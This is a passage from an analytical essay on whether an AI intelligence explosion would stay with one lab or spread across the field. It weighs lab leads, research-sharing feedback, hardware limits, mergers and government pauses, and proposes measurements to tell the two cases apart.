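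The calculation also assumes that the lead doesn't shrink when rivals speed up too, and the evidence on this is mixed. GPT-4's 352-day lead amounted to about six index points at the pace of that period, and a 108-day lead amounts to about four points at today's pace, so leads have shortened roughly as progress has quickened. But open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, so the lead over them has lengthened.

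### What could keep rivals close

Copying limits how long a lead can last, although even a two-week lead makes the leader four times as capable if capability doubles every week. Stealing a finished model is quicker than repeating the research, but the thief still needs enough chips to run it at scale.

Sharing can also turn an intelligence explosion into a global one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when organisations share improvements, progress across the whole field can become self-amplifying, even if no organisation could achieve this alone. Suppose each of four laboratories has a feedback strength of 0.5 from its own discoveries, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and gains another 0.2 from each of the other three. Each laboratory's total is then 1.1, so all four accelerate together.

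If the leader then stops publishing but keeps reading the others' work, each rival's feedback drops to 0.9. The leader's own acceleration eventually stops too, because its rivals supply fewer and fewer of the advances it needs, so in this example secrecy helps the leader only briefly. A lasting local explosion requires a project whose own feedback exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration puts feedback today at about 0.6 at most, and some of that presumably comes from other laboratories' discoveries.

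Hardware limits slow every project, but not always equally. Projects that depend on the same chip suppliers can't quickly multiply their computing power, and local opposition has slowed data centre construction in the United States. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects there in the first three months of 2026. But suppliers can favour one customer, and a leader with better algorithms gets more from each chip.

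A merger could matter more than several months of research. Suppose five companies have equal numbers of chips, and the leader's methods make its chips 1.7 times as productive as anyone else's, giving it 30% of the total capability. If it merges with one rival and runs its methods on both sets of chips, its share immediately rises to 53% without any scientific progress. This would be a large change in locality with no discontinuity in AI capability.

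Governments could lengthen or shorten leads. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global way to slow or pause frontier AI development. A pause that binds everyone preserves existing leads, but if only the leader pauses for three months, it gives up a three-month lead. A government could also combine its country's laboratories into one project, which would spread the gains less widely even if it made the work safer.

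*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives another reason to doubt a takeoff inside a single data centre. It argues that AI can become good at solving problems in general only by working on real ones, which takes time and requires people to deploy it widely. If so, rivals and governments would see much of what was happening. Wide deployment wouldn't necessarily make competitors equal, though, because the company with the most users would also gather the most experience.

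### Measurements that would separate local from global takeoff

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI assistance, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Comparable figures from several companies would also help to settle the question of locality:

| Measurement | Result that would suggest a local takeoff | Result that would suggest a global one |
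|---|---|---|
| Strength of research feedback | Above 1 within one laboratory | Above 1 only for the field as a whole |
| Rivals' lag as progress speeds up | Stays at three or four months | Shrinks in proportion |
| Time between a leader's first internal use of a model and its release | Grows to many doublings of capability | Stays below one doubling |
| Time a rival needs to reproduce a new method | Several doublings | Less than one doubling |
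| Leader's share of the world's AI chips | Rises towards half | Stays well below half |

Outsiders can already track the second of these with Epoch's index, at least for released models. If the doubling time of effective compute fell from 3.9 months to one month and rivals still took 108 days to catch up, the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow from about 1.9 times to about 12 times. If rivals caught up in four weeks instead, it would stay at about 1.9 times.
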